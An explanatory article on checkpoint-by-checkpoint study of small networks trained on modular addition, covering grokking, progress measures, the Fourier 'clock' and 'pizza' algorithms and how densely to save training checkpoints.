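# Checkpoint-by-checkpoint analysis of small networks trained on modular addition

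## What is checkpoint-by-checkpoint analysis, and why is it done on networks that add modulo a prime?

Checkpoint-by-checkpoint analysis is a way of studying how a neural network acquires an ability. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the function's outputs get closer to the right answers. At any point during training, a researcher can save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working network, so researchers can run it on any input, count its errors and examine how it works internally, just as they can with the finished network. A checkpoint study saves many checkpoints from a single training run and applies the same measurements to each.

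Much of the detailed work is on very small networks that add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. The network first memorises the sums in its training data. Thousands of steps later, it learns fairly quickly to correctly answer sums that were not in that data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

### Three views of a training run

Loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers. The training program computes it at every step, so the loss curve is a record of training that needs no extra computation. A network can learn a great deal while this curve stays flat, although engineers commonly read a flat curve as a sign that learning has stalled. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and chose in advance a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000.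 Within that window, the loss on the training sums varied by less than 8% in every run, while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. Their training rule takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient, so the exact figures are specific to that rule.

A second approach is to work out how the finished network computes its answers. This work has gone unusually far for modular addition, but it covers only the end of training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes the "reverse" question of which circuit a trained network contains from the "forward" question of why training on this data should produce that circuit. The two questions are separate because a mechanism could in principle compute the answer even if training never led to it.

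Checkpoint analysis repeats one measurement on every saved copy of a network. The measurement's definition stays fixed, because otherwise a bend in the resulting curve might come from a change in the measurement rather than in the network. Researchers usually work out how the final network works first, turn that understanding into a measurement, and then apply it to the earlier copies. They can plot the results beside the loss curve to show, for instance, how much of the output depends on a given mechanism at epoch 2,000 and at epoch 8,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). These curves show when and in what order the parts of a solution appear, which narrows the question of why they form but does not answer it.

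### Two senses of "emergent"

Much of the interest in sudden changes comes from the debate about emergent abilities, where "emergent" has two meanings. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. An ability can also emerge within a single training run, when an early checkpoint lacks it and a later one has it, although the network and its data have stayed the same size. Checkpoint studies of modular addition are about this second kind of emergence.

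Transitions during training may explain why some abilities appear only in larger models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a language model's loss during its initial training predicts its abilities better than its number of weights does, and that performance on a hard task stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold. If this is right, a larger model has an ability that a smaller one lacks because its training went past a transition that the smaller model's training never reached. An experiment on one small network cannot confirm this claim about language models.

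Both senses also face the same objection. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps with size might be a mirage caused by the choice of score. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, accuracy jumps, while the loss or the probability of the correct token (a word or piece of a word) improves smoothly. This is still disputed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in correct-token probability, both across model sizes and during training. The objection has less force for modular addition, because the loss on unseen sums also drops suddenly. Researchers have to look inside the network to find the quantities that change smoothly.

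### Modular addition as a learning problem

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where two hours after eleven o'clock is one o'clock. Modulo 113, 40 + 50 is still 90, but 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Each of the two inputs can be any whole number from 0 to 112, so the whole task is a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. The experimenter puts a random part of the table into the training set and keeps the rest as the test set, which never influences the weights. To do well on the test set, the network must correctly answer sums it wasn't trained on.

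The task is harder than it looks, because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. The input doesn't show that 18 is next to 17, or even that 18 is a quantity. The network has to learn any ordering of the numbers from the sums alone.

For every sum the network assigns a probability to each of the 113 possible answers. Accuracy is the share of sums for which the right answer gets the highest probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is finer:

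loss = −ln(probability given to the right answer), averaged over the sums

A network that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. Putting half the probability on the right answer gives a loss of 0.69, and putting 99% on it gives 0.01. Accuracy is the same in the last two cases if the right answer is the most probable one in both. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that a network that gets every training sum right can therefore still have any loss between zero and ln P. A network that puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers has a loss well above 4.73, so after memorising its training set, it can have a higher loss than an even guess on sums it wasn't trained on.

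Another ingredient is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight keeps its size only if the training examples keep pushing it back up, so weight decay favours solutions that need little total weight. It is a form of regularisation, the general name for such restraints on a network.

### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies large language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting its symbol tables. The tasks were tables of operations, most of them modulo 97: addition, subtraction, division, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations. They had presented an earlier version of the paper at a workshop in 2021.

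Researchers discovered grokking partly by luck. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model must see before it can add any two numbers, and they accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), Alethea Power recounts that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. After the extra training, the network was accurate on unseen data. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein, who used "grok" to mean understanding something so thoroughly that the observer merges with it.

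The best-known graph from this work shows division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, so anyone following the usual practice of stopping when test loss starts to climb would have missed the later rise in test accuracy. The run is an extreme case because Power and colleagues chose its settings, including the absence of weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

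Their other results included much of what later studies built on. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. For the composition of permutations, with 25–30% of the table in training, removing one more percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even with up to 95% of the table. When they plotted the weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers fell on a circle, but they did not explain how the network used the circle.

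### Hidden progress and progress measures

Later in 2022, Barak, Edelman and colleagues examined in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* whether anything happens during the long flat stretch, using a different task called sparse parity. The input is a string of n bits, and the right answer depends only on whether the number of ones among k particular positions is odd or even. The network has to find those positions. With 50 bits and three that matter, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two of the three positions right predicts the answer no better than chance. Accordingly, the error stayed at chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

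Barak and colleagues propose that, from the very start, each training step pushes the weights attached to the relevant bits slightly differently from the other weights, and that repeated steps amplify the difference. They proved versions of this for certain simplified networks. For one of them, they also proved that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time before success, so gradual progress can look like a long wait followed by a sudden jump. Their experiments are evidence against another explanation, that training moves at random until it hits the solution. A random search should sometimes succeed early, but they saw no such run over a million trials. They also found that the time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and much less on which examples came up.

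To make the gradual part visible, they proposed progress measures, which are single numbers computed from the current weights that predict the time to success. One was the largest distance any single weight had moved since the start of training. It grew steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on noise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the idea to modular addition with a stricter definition. They required a progress measure to come before the sudden change, vary more smoothly than it, and have a causal link to it. The causal condition matters because many quantities, such as the step count, rise smoothly before the jump without explaining it. Barak and colleagues derived their measures from a theory of how training amplifies the solution, while Nanda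 and colleagues reverse-engineered a trained network and built measures from what they found.

The two tasks also differ in where the improvement appears. In the main parity experiments, every step used fresh examples, so there was nothing to memorise and the training error itself fell suddenly. In grokking, the network improves on unseen data after it has fitted its training data. Barak and colleagues also got grokking from sparse parity when they restricted the network to a limited set of examples and added weight decay.

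### The standard setup

Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, which is simpler than the network in which Power's team found grokking. Its input is three symbols: the number a, the number b, and an equals sign. The calculation then runs through four parts.

1. The embedding is a table that replaces each symbol with a list of 128 numbers. A second small table adds a mark for the symbol's position.
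2. Four attention heads copy information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each head computes how much to take from either number.
3. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) has 512 neurons. Each one forms a weighted sum of what has arrived at the equals sign and outputs zero if that sum is negative.
4. The unembedding turns the result into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

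Together these parts have roughly 227,000 weights. The main experiment used the following settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Modulus P | 113 |
| Training set | 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830 |
| Test set | all other pairs, about 8,940 |
| Width (numbers per symbol) | 128 |
| Attention heads | 4, each of width 32 |
| MLP neurons | 512 |
| LayerNorm (a rescaling step common in transformers) | none |
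| Optimiser (the rule for updating weights) | AdamW, with the whole training set in every step |
| Learning rate (step size) | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 1 |
| Length of training | 40,000 epochs |

Because every step uses the whole training set ("full batch"), one epoch is one step. AdamW multiplies the weight decay of 1 by the learning rate, so each step removes only a thousandth of every weight. Without gradient updates to offset this decay, a weight would halve in about 690 steps and shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size in 10,000.

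Nanda and colleagues trained this network with five seeds, which set random choices such as the starting weights. All five runs had memorised the training sums by about epoch 1,400. In the main run, test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100% as the network used a circuit that represents the numbers as waves. The timing of this jump varied with the seed. They repeated the analysis at checkpoints across the main run, divided training into three phases, and found that the working circuit formed well before the jump.

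Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Power and colleagues' famous division run grokked without weight decay, but the two experiments differ in operation, depth and length, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Power and colleagues also updated the weights on small batches of examples, which adds noise, and they found that noise in training helps generalisation. In the standard setup, weight decay is probably what makes grokking reliable and reasonably quick.

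### What makes the task suitable

All 12,769 possible inputs fit in one table, so a researcher can run every checkpoint on all of them. This removes sampling error from test accuracy and from any other measurement that needs the network's complete behaviour. The right answer is also known and has a simple mathematical structure, so researchers can write down what a correct method would look like and check the weights for it, which nobody can do for a task like writing a polite reply to an email.

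Such experiments can also be reproduced quickly on a single graphics processor, as Power and colleagues noted, so it is practical to repeat a run with other seeds, save checkpoints densely, or go back for a measurement that nobody thought of the first time.

Finally, the change in behaviour is sharp enough to date. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking when training accuracy reaches 100% and test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs later. With a date for the change, a researcher can check whether some internal quantity moved first. The sharpness depends partly on how much training data the experimenter chooses to use, though. When Nanda and colleagues' networks had enough data, training and test loss fell together. The 30% split separates memorising and generalising enough to study each on its own.

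The same features make the task unrepresentative. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what neural networks do. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it took a great deal of manual work to understand the single circuit that solves their task, and that larger models use many circuits on much harder problems.

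## What algorithm does a trained network use to add modulo a prime?

Nanda and colleagues' measurements of earlier checkpoints depend on their account of how the finished network adds. Restricted loss, for example, is the network's error when its output keeps only the frequencies that the finished network relies on, so computing it requires knowing those frequencies. If their account is wrong, the measurements may track the wrong thing.

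### Numbers as angles

If the numbers 0 to P − 1 are spaced equally around a circle, like the hours on a clock, each number corresponds to an angle. Adding two numbers modulo P then amounts to adding their angles, because a full turn returns to the same point, just as adding P leaves a number unchanged modulo P.

A frequency is a whole number k that sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit on the circle. Going from x to x + 1 turns the angle by w = 2πk/P, or k/P of a full turn. The position of x has coordinates cos(wx) and sin(wx), which each trace a wave as x increases. Nanda and colleagues describe the trained network's algorithm as follows.

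1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), at a few frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the coordinates of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every candidate answer c, the last layers of weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

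4. The same weights add up these values over the frequencies, which gives the score for c.

The paper's list of steps misprints the first identity, with cos(wa) in place of cos(wb), but its later analysis has the correct form. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is highest for the correct answer c, which makes a + b − c a multiple of P.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, and a layer of weights can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. Most of the disagreement about the algorithm is about Step 2.

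### A worked example: 3 + 5 modulo 7

With P = 7 and k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. To three decimals, the embedding supplies

cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434, cos(5w) = −0.223, sin(5w) = −0.975

and the two identities in step 2 give

cos(w(3 + 5)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.623

sin(w(3 + 5)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.782

These are the coordinates of the point for the number 1, one step around the circle. Step 3 then compares that point with every candidate.

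| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |

The highest score belongs to 1, which is correct because 8 − 7 = 1.

### Why one frequency is not enough

With P = 113, the points lie much closer together. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores cos(2π × 14 × 8/113) = 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is 1 short of a full turn of 113. Any other single frequency has the same problem. When P is prime, every frequency places the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, so two wrong answers always score 0.998. The right answer scores 1, which is only about 0.0015 higher. To put 99% of the probability on it, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,400, and weight decay penalizes the large weights this would require.

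Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. At distance 8, frequency 14 gives 0.998, but frequency 35 gives −0.990, which almost cancels it. At distance 16, both give high scores (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 gives −0.65. (The paper prints −0.56, apparently with the digits swapped.) If this network's five frequencies have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

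### The discrete Fourier transform

Researchers find these waves with the discrete Fourier transform. Take anything the network computes from a single number x, such as one of the 128 entries in the embedding. It is a list of 113 values, one for each x. The transform rewrites the list as a constant plus 56 pairs of waves:

g(x) = constant + Σ [Aₖ cos(2πkx/113) + Bₖ sin(2πkx/113)], for k = 1 to 56

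The sum stops at frequency 56 because frequency 57 gives the same waves, apart from a sign. The transform turns the 113 values into 113 amplitudes, and the formula turns the amplitudes back into the values, so this change of coordinates loses no information. For a quantity that depends on both a and b, the transform runs over each in turn and gives 12,769 components, each the product of a wave in a and a wave in b.

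These coordinates suit addition because adding a fixed number to x shifts each wave without mixing the frequencies. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, shared waves can then represent the entire addition table, which otherwise looks like thousands of separate entries. For P = 113,

1 + 2 Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 1 to 56,

equals 113 when c is the right answer and exactly 0 when it is not. A network with five frequencies computes a small part of this sum, which is enough to put the right answer first.

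### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence that their main network works this way. The first is the periodic structure of its weights and activity. The embedding has sizeable amplitudes at only six of the 56 frequencies. The later layers make significant use of five of these, the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Of the 12,769 wave products that could appear in the scores, only 20 have a significant size, four for each key frequency.

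They then checked the mechanism in the weights that lead from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. These weights form a table, which ten waves (a cosine and a sine at each key frequency) reproduce with a remainder below 0.55% of its size. Each wave corresponds to one weighted combination of the neurons. For the cosine at frequency 14, that combination came to 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), whose coefficients are very nearly equal and opposite, as the identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires. For each of the ten combinations, a single wave in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance, meaning that it reproduced that share of the variation in the combination's values. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the final scores, which comprise 1.4 million numbers.

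Most individual neurons also specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from the waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance. The 44 neurons that belong to frequency 14 contribute only to the frequency-14 waves in the scores.

The fourth line of evidence was ablation, because a formula can fit well and still miss what the network depends on. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. This improvement has no practical importance, since either loss means more than 99.9999% of the probability is on the right answer, but it shows that the rest of the output was not useful. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the ten combinations from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse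 than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer equal probability.

The other four seeds gave the same results, so the algorithm recurs across runs. Each network had three or four key frequencies, which differed between runs.

The evidence is strongest for the last two steps and weaker on where the products in step 2 come from. Nanda and colleagues point to attention. A head multiplies waves when it mixes wave-shaped content from a and b in proportions that also vary as waves in a and b. In the main network, only two of the four heads did this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two just amplified the existing waves. The MLP presumably supplies the products for the remaining frequencies. Its neurons can create products by applying a nonlinear function to a sum. Squaring is the simplest example, since (cos(wa) + cos(wb))² contains 2 cos(wa) cos(wb).

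### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention so that every head copied equal amounts from a and b, which meant attention could not multiply. These networks also learned to add, but with a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues described. The paper calls this algorithm the pizza and the earlier one the clock.

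The pizza also starts from points on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint has coordinates

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza. The angle in the brackets is half of what the network needs. It can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ordinary neurons together make an absolute value. The resulting scores differ from the clock's by one factor:

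clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks every score when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the pairs (4, 4), (0, 1), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all have the answer 1, but their factors are 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. Using several frequencies also helps here, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

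Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas on a network with fixed attention, keeping only one circle in its embedding. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a network with ordinary attention answered 100% correctly with three. They also varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

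Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not cleanly fit either of the two named algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and around 10% of the deeper ones, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work.

### Are they different algorithms?

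In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one procedure. They model this procedure on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both sets.

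Because 113 is prime, the numbers modulo 113 have no exact cosets other than single numbers and the whole set. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each neuron is active only when the answer falls in such a set. One frequency roughly narrows down the answer, and several together identify it.

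They also prove how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > [2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For P = 113 and a lead of one tenth, four frequencies are enough for a 50% chance and six for a 90% chance. These numbers are close to the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. The number needed grows with the logarithm of P, so a much larger modulus needs only a few more.

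The evidence covers networks of one to four layers, with and without attention. In the networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron in every layer with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. When they trained networks on addition modulo 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that pick out exact cosets. These results are good evidence for a shared template, but the template deliberately doesn't specify how the weights carry out each step, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms were supposed to differ.

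In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They examined the summed inputs to the MLP's neurons, before the activation function. In two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza, the inputs to neurons of a single frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape that averaging two points on a circle produces. In both, the neurons were also most active when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern.

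Their result weakens the case for two separate algorithms, but it does not settle how the network of Nanda and colleagues works. The new networks were trained on 90% of the table with very light weight decay, whereas the standard setup uses 30% and much stronger decay. Zhong and colleagues had also measured a difference in behaviour. On a scale where 0 means the right answer's score depends only on a − b, their pizza example scored 0.17 and their clock example 0.85. Two networks with nearly the same first layer can still differ in this way.

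Part of the disagreement comes from measuring at different points. McCracken and colleagues fit a sum of one wave in a and one in b to each neuron's input, while Nanda and colleagues fit products of waves to the output. Both can be right, because applying the neuron's nonlinear activation function to the sum creates the products. They still disagree about whether attention forms an important share of the products before the MLP.

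### Many neurons, one answer

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how individually unreliable neurons together produce a correct answer. The network has no attention, only 512 neurons between input and output, and was trained on the whole table for addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron had one frequency and its own phase φ, the amount by which its wave is shifted sideways. The phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle.

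If a neuron squares its input, which makes the algebra simple, its contribution to the score of candidate c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise, but they depend on φ, so they cancel when summed over many neurons with evenly spread phases. He et al. call this majority voting.

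The remaining term is cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the pizza formula with a squared factor in place of the absolute value, so the majority vote largely explains how many neurons together implement the pizza algorithm. When every frequency is present, the squared factor gives the scores false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 6 and 3.

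He and colleagues trained their network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, and then swapped in other functions without retraining. With absolute values or squares, the network still answered every sum correctly. With a linear or cubic function, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance for 23 possible answers. The network relies on the part of the neuron's function that treats positive and negative inputs alike, and the pizza algorithm depends on the same part.

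The pizza algorithm has a weak spot because the two inputs share phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* analyses neurons with separate random phases for a and b, and proves that the probability of such a network giving the right sum approaches 1 as neurons are added. Averaged over the phases, the network's score for c is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock formula, even though the network has no attention to do the multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this arrangement in networks that receive a and b through separate weights. A clock-like output is therefore weak evidence that a network uses attention to multiply.

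The networks in these accounts also differ in how many frequencies they use. The network of He and colleagues used all 11 that exist modulo 23, while the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used a handful out of 56. McCracken and colleagues traced the difference to the networks' design. A single layer of neurons that receives each number as a bare symbol learns every frequency, and adding a trainable embedding or a second layer reduces them to a few. The researchers do not know why. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on a single frequency.

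### Other operations

Modular addition and the reorderings of five objects are both examples of groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn all groups the same way, by turning each element into a matrix and multiplying the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, which gives the Fourier algorithm. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found circuits built on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets explain both cases, but they have not tested the many groups between these two.

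The Fourier description fits better on tasks closer to the original. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons with aligned phases in a network that adds pairs of numbers, with one number in each pair added modulo 3 and the other modulo 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) covers image generators that receive pictures of a and b and draw the sum. In these models, the separate waves appear in the attention layer and their products appear in the next layer.

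Multiplication modulo a prime looked like an exception, because earlier studies had found that networks trained on it use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this to the order in which those studies listed the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Every number except zero is therefore a power of 3, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For 3 × 5, the exponents 1 and 5 add to 6, and 3⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, as 15 does. In the same way, multiplication modulo 113 becomes addition of exponents modulo 112.

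Nguyen trained the standard one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and applied the Fourier transform with the numbers in two different orders. In the usual order, no frequency stood out, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at one frequency. In order of their exponents, four key frequencies appeared and 496 neurons passed that threshold. About 80% of seeds gave the same mechanism. This workshop paper includes no ablations, so it shows the periodic structure but lacks the causal test that Nanda and colleagues ran for addition. Even so, the choice of coordinates can clearly hide a circuit. Tracking the usual frequencies across Nguyen's checkpoints would have revealed no key frequencies, even as the network learned to multiply.

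## When should checkpoints be saved, and what should be saved with them?

Keeping the weights as well as measurements of them is useful because researchers often find the best measurements last and have to redo their analysis. For example, anyone who had logged only the usual frequencies of Nguyen's multiplication networks would need the saved weights to measure every checkpoint again with the numbers in a different order. Neel Nanda advises people to understand the final network thoroughly before studying its training, but they have to choose the saving schedule before training starts.

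### How to space the checkpoints

The simplest schedule saves a checkpoint at regular step intervals. A logarithmic schedule makes each gap a fixed percentage of the steps taken so far, so checkpoints are closer together early in training than later. Researchers who already know roughly when a change happens can instead save most of their checkpoints around that time. The table applies these schedules to the 40,000 epochs of the standard run. Its numbers are calculated from the schedules, and the counts include epoch 0 and the last epoch.

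| Schedule | Copies | Gap near epoch 100 | Gap near epoch 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100 epochs | 401 | 100 | 100 |
| Each copy 2% later than the last | about 390 | 2 | 200 |
| Powers of two | 18 | 64 | 8,192 |
| Every 500 epochs, plus every 20 from 8,000 to 15,000 | 417 | 500 | 20 |

Evenly spaced checkpoints suit a first look, when nobody knows where the changes will come. They also suit questions about how fast something grows, because every gap covers the same amount of training. However, they capture little of the very beginning. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of checkpoints from the standard network, accuracy on the training sums passed 99% at epoch 136. The checkpoints are 100 epochs apart and start at epoch 100, so only one comes from before that point. Even spacing also produces many checkpoints from periods when little changes. From epoch 15,000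 onward, the frequencies in this network's embedding changed only by noise, so for that measurement the last 250 of the 400 checkpoints are near duplicates.

A logarithmic schedule suits questions about what a network learns first, and is safer when the length of the run is unknown. Power and colleagues' division run took close to a million steps to generalise. Saving every 100 steps would have produced about 10,000 checkpoints, compared with about 550 on the 2% schedule.

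For grokking, though, a logarithmic schedule can leave too few checkpoints around the transition. Test accuracy in the 575-lab run passed 90% at epoch 10,017, and a powers-of-two schedule saves no checkpoints between epochs 8,192 and 16,384. Three of the network's four key frequencies formed clean circles in the embedding within that gap, at epochs 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300. If only the checkpoints on either side were available, the three circles would seem to have formed together. Another frequency, which briefly made up 7% of the embedding around epoch 12,000 and then faded, would probably have gone unnoticed.

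Saving checkpoints densely around the transition is best for questions about order, such as whether some internal quantity changes before test accuracy does. Checkpoints 20 epochs apart will separate two changes that happen 60 epochs apart, while checkpoints 100 epochs apart may not. The epoch of the transition varies with the seed, so the researcher has to either use a wide dense window or find the transition in a first run.

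### Schedules that researchers have used

*Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), which replicates Nanda and colleagues' analysis using the public data from their main run, reports that the data contain a checkpoint every 100 epochs. For his small language models, which have one to four layers, Nanda saved about 200 checkpoints on a roughly exponential schedule. He advises saving more often early in training because more tends to happen in the first steps. That is sensible for language models, but in the standard modular addition run, test accuracy rises a quarter of the way through training, and evenly spaced checkpoints record the rise better.

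Biderman and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, combined the two kinds of spacing in a suite of language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They saved each model at step 0, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every 1,000th step until training ended at step 143,000. That makes 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints per model. An earlier release of ten GPT-2 models had 600 checkpoints per model but only two model sizes.

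Not every saved checkpoint has to be measured. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small Pythia sizes with nine new seeds each and kept Pythia's schedule of 154 checkpoints per run. To save computing time, they ran their accuracy tests on fewer than 30 checkpoints per run. Because the others were saved, anyone who wants finer curves can run the same tests on them.

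### What coarse spacing hides

A temporary drop in Pythia-160M's accuracy on one task shows the drawback of saving checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The model, which has 160 million weights, has to finish sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a basket to", where the right next word is "Anna". Choosing between the two names at random gives 50% accuracy. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that accuracy fell below chance before recovering in all 15 training runs examined, and that it was 41% in Pythia-160M during the drop.

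Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, trained this model again for its first 10,000 steps. They saved every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to 3,000 and every 200 after that, which comes to 104 copies where the original schedule has 21. The lowest point was at step 2,850. (The title of their related paper points to the cause: the model copies names before it learns to suppress the wrong one.)

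The original schedule saves a checkpoint at step 3,000, so a researcher using it could well have seen a low score. But the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 2,000 and 4,000, so the lowest score could have been anywhere between them, and a single low score is hard to distinguish from noise. In the dense run, many consecutive checkpoints show the score falling.

But the rerun did not exactly reproduce the original training run. Its loss on text outside the training data differed from the original model's by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward, so the original's low point may be somewhat earlier or later than step 2,850.

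### How much space the copies take

The standard network has about 227,000 weights, and a 32-bit number takes four bytes. The rest is arithmetic:

227,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.9 MB per checkpoint

400 checkpoints × 0.9 MB ≈ 360 MB for one every 100 epochs over 40,000

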